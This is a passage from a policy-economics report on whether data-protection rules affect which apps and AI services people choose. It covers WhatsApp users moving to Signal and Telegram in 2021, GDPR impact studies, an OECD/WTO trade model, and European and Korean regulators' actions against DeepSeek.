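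Facebook had been receiving most of that data since 2016. WhatsApp changed its policy that year to allow the sharing, and the change went mostly unnoticed, according to *What does the WhatsApp privacy update mean for you?* (2021) from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. The 2021 terms mainly concerned conversations with businesses. People therefore protested over the smaller change, which came with a deadline and a pop-up on every phone. TikTok's users also reacted to old wording when a new notice drew their attention to it.

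Many of them moved to Signal, a messaging app run by an American non-profit. Its downloads rose from 285,000 one week to 17.8 million the next, according to the German broadcaster DW, while downloads of its rival Telegram doubled to 15.7 million. The table shows new installs in the first four months of 2021, from *WhatsApp Rivals See Nearly 1,200% Growth Ahead of Privacy Policy Deadline* (Chan, 2021).

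| App | January | April | January to April | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 50.6 million | 2.8 million | 64.6 million | +1,192% |
| Telegram | 63.5 million | 26.2 million | 161 million | +98% |
| WhatsApp | | | 172.3 million | −43% |

Signal's surge was mostly over by February, when its installs fell by 86 percent to about 7 million. WhatsApp still had more new installs than either rival over the four months. The 43 percent fall in WhatsApp's installs is a poor measure of how many people quit the app, because installs count new users, and in many countries it had few left to attract.

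Signal kept some of the users it gained. The statistics site Backlinko estimates that it had about 20 million monthly users in December 2020 and, in its latest estimate, 70 to 100 million. Annual downloads settled at around 27 million from 2022 to 2024, about twice the 2020 figure. Some of the later growth must have had other causes, but a once fairly obscure app has kept a much larger audience for years. Neither TikTok's rivals nor RedNote had a comparable lasting gain from people leaving TikTok.

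Most people who joined Signal or Telegram did not leave WhatsApp. Aarhus University's *Are we really free to choose how we communicate online?* describes a study by Carla Griggio, Midas Nouwens and Clemens Klokmose in which 26 percent of WhatsApp users wanted to switch because of the new terms. Only a quarter of those users, about 6.5 percent of the sample, managed to switch, and 0.5 percent of the sample uninstalled WhatsApp. Network effects and features that the other apps lacked were main reasons people stayed. People also disliked having their contacts spread across several apps.

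In a February 2021 survey cited in EMARKETER's *WhatsApp*, 13.7 percent of internet users in Brazil planned to stop using the app, which reached 99.8 percent of people there who used messaging apps on their phones. If they behaved like the people in the Danish researchers' study, few of them stopped. WhatsApp kept growing, and *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025) describes how security researchers listed three billion accounts.

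A quarter of the people in the study wanted to leave, so the small number of departures does not prove that the other 99.5 percent were indifferent. The teacher in Lisbon could install Signal in a minute, but she could not make her sister, her clinic and her choir switch too. Many people probably used Signal with a few contacts and kept WhatsApp for everyone else, a response to privacy concerns that a count of uninstalls would miss.

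Other events also pushed people towards new apps. Elon Musk told his 41.9 million Twitter followers to "Use Signal", and Twitter's chief executive passed the message on (Goodfellow, 2021). The attack on the US Capitol took place the same week, and Fortune (2021) describes its aftermath, when social networks cracked down on Trump and his supporters, as a second reason for the rush. The crackdown probably helped Telegram more than Signal, because Telegram hosts large public channels with little moderation.

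### What the rush reveals about rules

WhatsApp's case is a rare test of whether a data law affects which service people use. Fortune explained that users in the EU and the United Kingdom received a policy without the disputed changes because privacy law there was stricter and European regulators had fined Facebook over WhatsApp data some years earlier. Europeans therefore had much less reason than Indians or Brazilians to leave over the terms themselves.

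Yet Signal overtook WhatsApp as the top free app in Apple's store in Germany, France, Austria and Finland on 9 January, the same day as in India. Charts rank apps within a country, and a fairly small number of downloads can put an app at the top, so they cannot show whether as many Europeans as Indians moved. But the European exemption did not prevent a rush to Signal. It made a real difference to how WhatsApp treated Europeans, but many either had not heard of it or did not think it was enough.

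Users did not choose their new apps for the strength of the law behind them, either. Signal is American and subject to American disclosure rules. Its appeal is technical, because it encrypts every message and keeps very little information about its users, so a company or government has almost nothing to read. This protection works in any country and needs no regulator to enforce it.

Telegram's gains are harder to reconcile with a demand for protection. *Narratives* (2022), a study of app reviews, found that many people thought of Telegram as the private choice even though its policy also allows it to collect user data. Telegram encrypts ordinary chats only between the user and its servers, and uses end-to-end encryption only in its optional "secret chats", as one puzzled reviewer noticed. Some people who left WhatsApp over privacy therefore moved their conversations to a service that could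 read them. They may have wanted to get away from Facebook, and they did, but they chose Telegram because of its reputation rather than its rules.

This is how the lemons problem would look in practice, with users relying on a famous person's advice, a brand's image or a friend's choice. A government could attract these users by making its rules well known abroad, but a company with good marketing and a loose privacy policy could attract them too.

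### Estimates and missing comparisons

Most of these figures come from analytics companies that estimate total use from samples of phones, app store rankings and web traffic. The companies seldom publish margins of error, and they can disagree about whether use is rising or falling. Apptopia's *TikTok DAU Growth Has Fallen, Churned Users Are Not Going to Competitors* reports that fewer Americans opened TikTok daily in every month of 2025 than a year earlier, while Similarweb's estimates rose from 82.2 million daily users in mid-January 2025 to about 92 million a year later. Given this disagreement, the exact size of the drop of 4 to 6 million people over a few days is uncertain, though the drop itself is believable because it followed known events.

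Apptopia also found that people who stopped using TikTok spent less time on Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook, and more on television apps and gambling. They may have been tired of social media in general, so a fall in TikTok's audience in the year of a political dispute does not necessarily reflect objections to its owners or data practices. India's users, who lost TikTok overnight, moved to Instagram instead, so evidence about people who drift away from an app cannot be applied to people who are forced off it, or the reverse.

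Comparing groups of users could help separate the overlapping causes, which better estimates would not do. WhatsApp's notice divided users by the law that covered them, with Europeans in one group and most of the world in the other, as a researcher might have done. Data on how many people in each group reduced their use of WhatsApp would show whether the protection mattered. App store charts are too crude for this.

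Network effects create a different difficulty, which *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* helps to measure. The experiment used real payments to find out how much other social apps were worth to people who had to give up TikTok. It drew on 900 American users aged 18 to 27, at a time when a ban looked possible. The other apps gained more value when everyone would lose TikTok together than when one person gave it up alone, because a ban also moves the people a user follows. The difference was sometimes large enough to change which apps counted as substitutes.

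A privacy scandal falls between these two situations. Each person decides alone, but news coverage and a celebrity's advice can persuade many people to decide in the same week. That is probably why Signal gained so many users in January 2021 and so few after 2016, when the same data had already begun to flow. The number who switch after a scandal therefore depends on both how much people value privacy and how well they coordinate, and it understates how many would switch if their contacts came with them.

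Chatbots are more like TikTok than WhatsApp because they have weaker network effects. TikTok keeps people mainly through a feed that has learned their tastes. A privacy scandal could therefore move a larger share of chatbot users than WhatsApp lost in 2021. But TikTok's American users, who could also leave without needing their contacts to move too, were almost all back within about two weeks.

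## What the GDPR did to use, supply and trade

The apps that gained and lost users in 2021 and 2025 did so amid headlines, bans and power cuts, so it is hard to tell what the law contributed. The GDPR offers a longer record. It took effect across the EU on 25 May 2018 and bound almost every firm that handled Europeans' data. Economists have since studied its effects on websites, apps, investment and trade. If enforceable guarantees win users, some of these studies should show it.

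### A comparison group that the law also reached

Most studies of the GDPR use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that visits to European websites fell from 100 to 93 after the law took effect, while visits to American websites fell from 100 to 97. If European traffic would otherwise have followed the American trend, the law reduced visits to European sites by four in every hundred. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, explains why American sites are a poor comparison. The GDPR applies to foreign firms that serve people in the EU, some global firms applied the new procedures to all their customers, and the publicity made people everywhere think about privacy. If the law caused one of the three lost American visits, it reduced European visits by five, not four.

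To get round this, some researchers compare each website with itself a year earlier, and others compare industries that sell a lot to Europe with industries that sell little. Both methods rely on assumptions. The first, for example, assumes that nothing else changed between one year and the next.

The law also changed what researchers can count. A website that measures its audience with tracking software records only the people who agree to tracking. If 12 percent of visitors refuse, recorded traffic falls by 12 percent even if just as many people visit.

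Firms also complied unevenly. Johnson notes that most firms in one survey had not complied by the deadline, and that regulators did not fine websites and their advertising partners until the end of 2020. Studies of the first two years therefore measure the effects of a law that many firms partly ignored. A better enforced law might attract users even if this one did not.

### Fewer recorded visits

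Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver (2024), in *Regulating Privacy Online*, examined 1,084 online firms that use Adobe's software to measure their audiences. After the GDPR deadline, the software recorded 12 percent fewer page views by EU users and 12 percent less revenue. Part of that fall was a real loss, and part was activity that went unrecorded because people refused tracking. Johnson's review estimates that the real loss was at least about 0.5 percent, and it could be as high as 12 percent. The review links the loss to weaker marketing, because visits that began with an email or a display advertisement fell more than visits by people who went straight to the site.

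Miller, Skiera and Schmitt (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage*, study 6,387 popular websites in 13 countries from July 2017 to December 2019. They treat a visit as subject to the GDPR if either the user or the website is in the EU, and use visits by non-Europeans to non-European sites to estimate what would have happened without the law. Weekly visits were 4.9 percent below that estimate three months after the law took effect and 10 percent below it after 18 months. By then the number of visitors had fallen by 6.6 percent and visits per person by only 0.6 percent, so most of the loss came from people who stopped visiting altogether.

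The change in visits varied widely across sites. After 18 months, 55 percent of the sites had lost a significant share of their visits and 24 percent had gained visits. The smallest tenth of sites lost 21 percent of their visits and the largest tenth lost 9 percent. Sites that people use for pleasure lost more than sites that serve a practical purpose.

The losses deepened during the months when regulators began to take action against firms, while the share of visitors who left a site immediately did not change. This pattern fits badly with annoyance at consent pop-ups, which should have caused the greatest losses when the pop-ups appeared and smaller ones as people got used to them. Miller and colleagues favour two other explanations. Sites had less personal data to target advertising at new visitors, and the law and its enforcement reminded people how much data sites collect. If the second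 explanation is right, a privacy law can make people warier of the services it covers, although its supporters expect the opposite.

The reliability of these numbers depends on their source. According to Johnson, an earlier version of the study used estimates from Similarweb, which combines a panel of internet users with visit counts that some websites share. *Do Third-Party Web Traffic Estimates Preserve Causal Variation?* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) tests whether such estimates reflect sudden events. Google's search engine suffered a worldwide disruption on 1 May 2024, and Microsoft's Bing was down for several hours on 23 May. Clicks from each search engine to other websites should have dropped on the day of its disruption, but Similarweb's figures for 7,791 large sites show no clear drop on either day.

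The likely reason is smoothing, in which the company blends new data with a prediction from past traffic. If the prediction has weight *λ* and has not yet reacted to an event, then

*reported effect* = (1 − *λ*) × *true effect*

With a smoothing weight of one half, a sudden fall of 10 percent first appears as a fall of 5 percent, and the rest appears later, as if people had reacted gradually. Smoothing could therefore make Miller and colleagues' three-month estimate too small, though it can hardly explain a decline that kept growing for a year and a half. The losses could also look too large, because websites' own visit counts leave out people who refuse tracking. Unless Similarweb corrects for this, those people appear to have left.

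Johnson describes two more studies that used outside estimates of traffic. Congiu and colleagues found that visits fell 15 percent in 2019, while Lefrere and colleagues found that traffic to European sites was fairly stable. Together these studies make a rise in average traffic very unlikely, but it is still unclear whether the fall was closer to 1 percent or 10 percent.

### Apps, start-ups and the cost of data

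*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47 percent. Most apps attract few users, but developers cannot predict which ones will succeed, so fewer launches also mean fewer hits. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the number of launches. Using a model of demand, Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose 32 percent of the benefit they get from apps, before counting any gain in privacy.

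Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google caused most of this drop in apps. In December 2017 Google announced that it would remove apps that developers had not kept technically up to date, the first clean-up on that scale in the store's ten years. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR applied. Apple's app store serves Europeans under the same law, but Apple had always removed outdated apps. Its store shrank only from 2.03 million to 1.96 million apps between the second and third quarters of 2018, in line with a decline that had begun two years earlier.

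This reply is convincing about the sudden exit but less complete on new apps, although Google also tightened its checks on those. Some of the loss was certainly due to the law. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The survey did not reach developers who had given up entirely, and its figures are shares of developers, not of apps. Even so, its results suggest the law caused a loss of well under a third.

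Investment also fell. Jia and colleagues, whose work Johnson reviews, compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States and found that the GDPR cut the number of EU deals by 26 percent. The drop was largest for young companies and those that handled consumer data, and foreign investors reduced their funding more than European ones did. Uncertainty about the cost of compliance seems to have mattered more to investors, at least at first, than the prospect that strict rules would win European start-ups customers around the world.

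Established firms kept less data. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compares firms that operate only in the EU with similar firms that operate only in the United States. It uses seven years of records from a global cloud computing company, which Johnson identifies as Microsoft. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26 percent less data than the American ones and used 15 percent less computing power.

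Holding less data is good for privacy, because a firm cannot leak data it does not hold. But Demirer and colleagues estimate that the firms behaved as if data had become 22 percent more expensive, with larger increases for smaller firms. Data accounts for less than a quarter of what firms spend on storing and processing information, and information is a small part of most budgets. Total production costs therefore rose by only about 0.6 percent for software firms, 0.2 percent for other services and 0.1 percent for manufacturers. An AI developer depends on data more than a typical software firm does, so its costs may have risen by more. The estimate excludes multinational companies and any effect on innovation.

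Several findings suggest that the GDPR burdened small firms more than large ones. Small websites lost more visits than large ones. Johnson cites two teams that found that the market for website advertising and analytics technology became more concentrated immediately after the deadline. When websites have to share users' data with fewer companies, they tend to keep the big ones. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), an international review of web tracking, likewise reports that fewer and larger companies now dominate the business. The GDPR may therefore have made it harder for small European firms to compete with large foreign ones.

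### The protection people received

The law reduced tracking, at least for a while. Several teams found that websites shared data with fewer vendors after May 2018, and *Global Web, Local Privacy?* reports that companies also exchanged fewer of the identifiers that let them recognise a person across sites. Johnson notes that the number of vendors returned to its old level within a few months, perhaps because regulators were slow to act and the industry was growing anyway. Apps also became less intrusive, although Janßen and colleagues note that this partly continued an earlier trend.

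Some of the GDPR's protection reached people outside Europe. Peukert and colleagues loaded websites as an American visitor would and found that European sites with mainly European audiences had cut their vendors most, so Americans who used those sites gained privacy too. But the protection did not clearly favour European firms among European users. Johnson and his co-authors loaded websites as a French visitor would and found that foreign sites with few European users had cut vendors more than sites with mostly European users. Their explanation is that fines can reach 4 percent of a firm's worldwide revenue, while a foreign site with few European visitors earns little from tracking them.

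After the GDPR, the people who still agreed to tracking were easier to follow. Aridor and colleagues studied an intermediary that collects search data from travel websites and uses it to target offers. Some users refused consent after the law took effect, so the intermediary could no longer track them, but those who remained had longer search histories. Before the law, people who disliked tracking often deleted their cookies, which made one person look like several. Once they could refuse outright, the remaining records became clearer. This made the loss of data less damaging to the intermediary, but it also meant that one person's refusal could make others easier to predict.

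The best evidence that a firm can profit from compliance comes from a field experiment, which avoids the problem of finding a control group. Godinho de Matos and Adjerid worked with a large European telecommunications company that needed new permission to send its customers marketing. It emailed some customers at once and others later. The email led more customers to agree, and the company sent them more marketing and earned more from them. The extra revenue came from advertising to existing customers, though, so the experiment does not show that the guarantee attracted new ones.

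### Did European services gain users?

None of these studies finds that the GDPR raised demand for European services, at home or abroad, although few looked for such an effect directly. A choice experiment from before the law took effect shows that demand for its protections could exist. Sobolewski and Paliński found that Polish students valued four of the new rights at €6.50 per person per month. Like the experiments on AI services, theirs described the rights to participants and asked what they were worth.

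*Digital Trade, Data Protection and the EU Adequacy Club* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Frey and Presidente that the GDPR reduced profits by about 8 percent and sales by 2 percent, because of the cost of complying with the rules on Europeans' data. The GDPR could still have increased demand, since higher costs would have pushed sales down at the same time.

The finding closest to a positive result is that 24 percent of websites gained visits. These may include sites that people trusted more once the law applied, or large and useful sites that drew visitors from weaker ones. Miller and colleagues interpret the pattern as a shift of activity between sites, and it does not show whether the gains went to European firms.

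Visits to European websites by people outside the EU would be a much better test, because the GDPR sets European sites apart from most rivals only outside the EU. If strict rules attracted foreigners, those visits should have held up better than other visits. Miller and colleagues have data on them, but their headline figures combine them with visits by Europeans. Until someone reports them separately, there is no good measure of the effect that matters most for exports.

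There is little evidence that the GDPR made people more trusting, which it would have to do to draw them in through trust. According to Johnson, surveys of Norwegian students in 2018, 2019 and 2020 found no increase in their awareness of privacy or their sense of control over their data. *GDPR* (2024), a study of workers who had put the law into practice, quotes a later survey in which 9 percent said their trust in organisations that hold their data had risen over the past year, 23 percent said it had fallen, and 68 percent reported no change. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) describes a survey of more than 26,000 European internet users, which found that people who knew more about data protection law were no less worried about their privacy.

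However, *GDPR* also cites research from 2020 that credits the law with a significant role in customers' trust, through stronger rights and greater transparency. *Evaluating the Effects of Digital Privacy Regulations on User Trust* (2024) suggests one reason for the disagreement. Its Dutch interviewees generally trusted online shops at first glance because the shops' policies said they valued privacy. A law can do little to increase trust among people who already trust a shop without reading its policy.

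### ITIF's case against stricter rules

The most direct criticism of the trust argument came two months after the GDPR took effect, in *Why Stronger Privacy Regulations Do Not Spur Increased Internet Use* (McQuinn and Castro, 2018). The paper was written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank whose funders include technology companies. It quotes American and European officials who assumed that stricter rules create trust and that trust creates use. One European Commission vice-president wrote that without trust, "people will not use digital services".

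McQuinn and Castro dispute both links. People often use services they say they distrust. In a 2014 Gallup survey, 2 percent of Americans expressed trust in social networking websites, yet 62 percent of adults used social media that year. In an experiment with a dating app, people were equally willing to share their sexual history whether or not the privacy policy said that the company would sell it. Stricter rules also cost money, which leaves less to spend on better products. They therefore describe the relationship between regulation and use as an inverted U, in which a baseline of protection helps but each further rule adds little trust and makes services more expensive, worse or scarcer. They believed that the United States already had that baseline and that the GDPR went too far.

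ITIF represents the side that would pay for stricter rules, and in July 2018 it had no data on the GDPR's effects. Its predictions have still held up fairly well. Trust did not clearly rise, visits to websites probably fell, and investment fell. The later evidence does not show that the United States had found the best level of strictness, because no study has measured how outcomes change as rules get stricter.

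The best reply to ITIF starts from its concession that a baseline of regulation matters. McQuinn and Castro accept that strict safety rules helped make people comfortable with flying. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the general reason, known as the lemons problem. When buyers struggle to judge a product, safety regulation can make the market larger. The paper adds that this can reverse if buyers have another way to recognise quality. The disagreement is then about whether a product is closer to an aeroplane or a shopping site. Chatbot users cannot see who reads their questions, so chatbots may need a higher baseline than websites did in 2018.

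The gap between trust and use is also weaker evidence than it looks, because network effects can keep people on a service they distrust. Less use is not always a failure. If some people left websites because they learned how much data those sites collected, they may be better off.

This reply gives a good reason to think that rules can enlarge a market or make it safer, but it does not show that users would favour firms from the country that made the rules. Similarly, a traveller who trusts aviation safety may still fly with the cheapest airline that meets the standard.

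### Trust in the OECD–WTO trade model

*Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025), a joint report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the World Trade Organization (WTO), gives a more optimistic estimate of the value of trust. It simulates how world trade would respond if countries changed their rules on sending data abroad. It sorts these rules into four types: no regulation, open safeguards (firms may send data abroad but remain responsible for it), pre-authorised safeguards (including standard contract clauses and adequacy decisions), and case-by-case permission.

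Rules enter the model in two main ways. They raise the cost of exporting, and safeguards make consumers willing to pay more for a country's products. The table shows how much each scenario changes these two inputs worldwide and the resulting change in exports and GDP.

| Scenario | Trade costs | Willingness to pay | Exports | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All countries drop their rules on data flows | −2.31% | −3.35% | −2.12% | −0.91% |
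| All countries adopt open or pre-authorised safeguards | −1.54% | +1.50% | +3.60% | +1.77% |
| Rival blocs demand case-by-case permission from each other | +1.40% | −0.79% | −1.76% | −0.94% |
| All countries demand case-by-case permission | +6.90% | −3.46% | −8.45% | −4.53% |

When all countries adopt safeguards, those that used to demand case-by-case permission benefit from both lower costs and greater trust. Countries that had no rules face higher costs, but the benefit of greater trust outweighs them. When all countries drop their rules, trade costs fall, but consumers' willingness to pay falls by more.

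The cost side rests on trade data. OECD/WTO use a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the obstacles between them, such as distance. They estimate how exports vary with an index of each country's restrictions on digital trade, then convert the effect into an equivalent rise in costs:

*cost increase* = *e*<sup>*β* × *ΔR* / *θ*</sup> − 1

Here *β* is the strength of the effect, *ΔR* is the change in the index, and *θ* is how strongly trade responds to costs. Across all sectors, *β* is about 9. A move from safeguards to case-by-case permission raises the index by 0.04. With an illustrative *θ* of 5, exporting would become about 7 percent more expensive. OECD/WTO's own estimates range from 1.6 percent for computer equipment to 23 percent for some business services.

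The OECD/WTO estimate of the effect of trust is based on the opinions of 85 firms that answered an online questionnaire in May and June 2022. Three-quarters of the firms were large, and 25 were in Japan. Asked whether rules requiring safeguards could have "a positive impact on trust and therefore sales", about 55 percent said yes and about a third did not know. On average, the firms expected open safeguards to raise sales by 13.5 percent and the cost of managing data by 9.5 percent. OECD/WTO multiply the trade costs from the gravity model by the ratio of these two effects, about 1.4. In the example above, a cost of 7 percent would therefore come with a gain in sales of roughly 10 percent from trust.

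This method has several weaknesses. The firms guessed how their customers would react, and OECD/WTO asked no consumers. The calculation also makes trust grow in proportion to cost, so a more burdensome safeguard automatically creates more trust. And the firms estimated the rise in data management costs, which make up about 11 percent of their expenses, while the model applies the ratio to the full cost of trading. That mismatch could make the trust effect too small instead of too large, but it shows that the estimate is only loosely tied to measurements. OECD/WTO acknowledge that trust "is assumed to be demand enhancing" and present the questionnaire as a starting point for further work.

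Dropping all rules on data flows would raise world exports by 1.86 percent and GDP by 1.28 percent if trust is left out, but would lower both if trust is included. If the outcome changes roughly in proportion to the trust effect, that effect must be at least about half as large as the OECD and WTO assume for exports to fall, and nearly 60 percent as large for GDP to fall. The gain from safeguards depends less on the assumed trust effect, because part of the gain comes from countries that relax very strict rules and so trade more cheaply.

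The gain of 3.6 percent, if correct, would come from countries everywhere adopting safeguards, not from having the strictest law. Low- and lower-middle-income countries would gain more than 4 percent of GDP, while high-income countries would gain about 0.5 percent, mostly because their trading partners would become richer. Europe already has safeguards, so its own costs and trustworthiness would stay the same. If foreign customers value its protections, it would lose some of its advantage as other countries caught up.

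Data localisation does worse in the same model. Only 15 percent of the firms saw a benefit from rules that require local storage, and those firms put it at about 3 percent of sales. OECD/WTO therefore assign storage rules no trust effect of their own. Removing all existing localisation rules would raise world exports by 0.26 percent. The firms' view is in tension with the Smart-Scan experiment, in which people preferred servers in their own jurisdiction. But the questionnaire asked what firms expected, and many may not know how their customers feel about local storage.

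### What adequacy decisions did to trade

Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues (2026) studied the 14 adequacy decisions that the EU made between 2000 and 2020. They find that a decision increases digital trade between the EU and the partner country by 7 to 9 percent compared with their non-digital trade. This comparison removes the effect of anything that raised all trade between the two, such as a friendlier political relationship. The 2025 draft of the paper also shows that partners' digital trade looked no different from that of other countries in the years before a decision, but was higher afterwards, clearly so from the second year.

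Much of the gain may depend on the United States. Trade also grew between countries that had each received an adequacy decision, since they may pass Europeans' data among themselves, but in the published version this happened only when the United States was part of the group. The draft also attributed much of the growth in trade with the EU itself to the American agreements. ITIF, in *Unlocking EU Global Digital Trade* (2023), read an earlier version as showing that the decisions affect EU digital trade only if data can flow to the United States. That goes further than the published abstract, which ties only the growth among partners to American membership.

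The American role in these gains fits better with large American digital companies getting an easier way to receive European data than with demand for strict privacy law. The United States has no general privacy statute, and the EU's highest court struck down both of the American arrangements in the study. If customers were rewarding strictness, the largest effects should have come with countries whose laws most resemble the GDPR.

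Ferracane and colleagues attribute the gains to lower costs for firms. Without an adequacy decision, a French hotel chain that wants a Japanese company to run its booking system must usually sign standard contract clauses, pay lawyers and data specialists, and revise the paperwork whenever the processing changes. The EU's adequacy decision on Japan removes most of this work and expense, so the chain is more likely to buy from Japan and digital trade rises. The hotel's guests did not choose the Japanese company and may never hear of it, so trade would have grown in the same way even if none of them had cared about privacy.

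The study measures trade between the EU and its partners in both directions, so an increase does not mean that European suppliers won customers. A European firm's purchase of American software counts the same as a sale of European software abroad. An adequacy decision makes foreign services easier to buy in Europe, which can strengthen European firms' competitors.

Another reason trade statistics are a poor guide to individual choices is that they record payments, and many people pay nothing for the chatbots and social networks they use. If thousands of people in Nairobi moved from a free American chatbot to a free European one because of the GDPR, exports might hardly change.

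## Chinese and American AI services in use: the DeepSeek case

DeepSeek's chatbot is a useful test because regulators in different countries treated the same service differently. It is free, so its spread barely appears in trade statistics. The company released the app worldwide on 15 January 2025, and by the end of the month it had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American app store. If data protection rules shape which AI people use, DeepSeek should have lost users where regulators acted against it, kept users where regulators did not act, and perhaps regained users where it agreed to comply.

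### Italy's order and the website that stayed open

On 28 January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, what it did with the data and whether it stored them in China. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had no plans to enter the Italian market, had removed its app from the Italian stores, and was not subject to the GDPR. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) rejected the last claim, because people in Italy could still use the service, and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing their data immediately. The Garante found that the privacy policy was only in English and did not give a legal ground for each use of data. DeepSeek also had no representative in the EU, and it stored Italians' data in China without the safeguards the GDPR requires.

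*DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) calls this order a ban, but it bound only the company. The order did not require Italian internet providers to block the website, which still worked for registered users on the day it was issued. The chatbot was still working in December 2025, when officials from another Italian authority asked it a question in Italian and got an answer.

Those officials worked for the competition authority, AGCM, which also enforces consumer law and was investigating whether DeepSeek warned people clearly enough that its answers could be false. According to the decision by AGCM (2025), DeepSeek promised a permanent warning in Italian and Italian terms of use, both shown automatically to anyone with an Italian internet address. AGCM described this as the first national version of the site. AGCM was therefore negotiating how DeepSeek should serve Italians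 even though the Garante, the data protection authority, had told it to stop handling their data. The promise also implies that DeepSeek can recognise Italian visitors and could turn them away. Christakis reported in early 2026 that the Garante's order was still in force.

The Garante had already applied the same law to ChatGPT, the leading American service, and interrupted it more severely than DeepSeek. In March 2023 it suspended ChatGPT because OpenAI told users too little about their data, had no valid legal ground for training on personal data and did not check users' ages, and because the chatbot gave inaccurate answers. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, then added clearer privacy notices and let users opt out of having their data used for training, and the Garante allowed ChatGPT to return within weeks. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million over its early practices,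 and the company appealed.

### Berlin's request to Apple and Google

Christakis counts 13 European jurisdictions that investigated DeepSeek. Most of the investigations led to questions and public warnings. In Portugal, the consumer organisation DECO Proteste complained to the regulator, but people there could still open DeepSeek's website. The Greek authority had more success with a narrower demand. On 21 May 2025 it ordered DeepSeek to appoint an EU representative, and the company did so within a week.

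Berlin's data protection commissioner went furthest. On 6 May 2025 the commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from the German app stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for doing so. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June the commissioner reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that lets anyone notify a platform of such content. The platform must consider the notice but need not agree with it. Apple and Google both declined to act, and Christakis and Raj found the app still in the German stores in January 2026.

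The commissioner's legal argument may have made refusal easier because it relied on the GDPR's transfer rules, which probably do not cover DeepSeek's app. The Garante had avoided this problem by basing its order on other articles, including the one on security, but it could not make DeepSeek obey either.

### South Korea's suspension

DeepSeek cooperated much more with South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission. The commission sent the company questions on 31 January 2025, and on 15 February DeepSeek withdrew its app from the Korean stores at the commission's suggestion. This stopped new downloads, but the Korea Times (2025) reported that people who had already installed the app could keep using it and that anyone could still use the website.

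The commission found that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to four companies in China and the United States. The data included the full text of people's prompts, which went to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a company linked to ByteDance. In Daum's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*, an official noted that ChatGPT also sent data abroad, but objected mainly that DeepSeek had neither told its users nor asked their permission.

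From 17 March, while the inspection was under way, DeepSeek let users refuse to have their prompts used for training. It submitted a privacy policy in Korean on 28 March, began checking users' ages, and stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine on 10 April. The app returned to the stores on 28 April, about ten weeks after it had left. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reported that the company had accepted only part of the commission's recommendations.

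Christakis and Raj infer several possible reasons why DeepSeek cooperated in Seoul and resisted in Rome and Berlin. The Korean commission had a record of severe penalties, including an order to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. Korean law also makes some foreign firms answerable through a local entity, and the Korean market may have mattered more to DeepSeek than any single European one. DeepSeek had fewer than 200 employees and faced a dozen regulators at once, so it may also have dealt with the most pressing one first.

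Compliance was uneven over a year later. In September 2026 the commission told DeepSeek and four other companies to improve how they handled privacy requests, according to NewsTomato's *개인정보 문의에 외국어 회신…개보위, 뤼튼·오픈AI 등 개선권고* (2026). DeepSeek answered Korean users in Chinese. OpenAI's local agent referred callers to an email address, but messages sent there got no reply. The Korean AI company Wrtn did not answer at all. Koreans who chose Wrtn hoping to enforce their rights more easily would have done no better on this test than DeepSeek users.

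### Where people use DeepSeek

The table combines Microsoft's estimates of DeepSeek's market share by country for late 2025 with what regulators did. The shares for Iran, Syria, Ethiopia and Zimbabwe come from Christakis and Raj's account of the same data.

| Country | DeepSeek's share | American AI services | Regulatory action on the consumer app |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 89% | Not officially offered | None |
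| Belarus | 56% | Restricted | None known |
| Cuba | 49% | Restricted | None known |
| Russia | 43% | Restricted | None known |
| Iran | 25% | Restricted | None known |
| Syria | 23% | Restricted | None known |
| Ethiopia | 18% | Costly for many | None known |
| Zimbabwe | 17% | Costly for many | None known |
| Germany | Low | Available | Berlin's request, which the stores declined |
| Italy | Low | Available | App withdrawn, website open |
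| South Korea | Minimal | Available | New downloads suspended for ten weeks |
| Israel | Minimal | Available | None known |

The DeepSeek shares presumably come from the same adjusted records from Microsoft's software as the company's estimates of total AI use. The less a country uses Microsoft's software, the more its figure depends on the adjustment. Many Africans go online only by phone, so the African figures are probably among the least certain.

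Microsoft also competes with DeepSeek through its own assistant, Copilot, and its large investment in OpenAI. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, used the findings to warn Western governments against neglecting Africa. The company therefore has a reason to stress Chinese gains in poorer countries, but not to understate DeepSeek's use in Europe.

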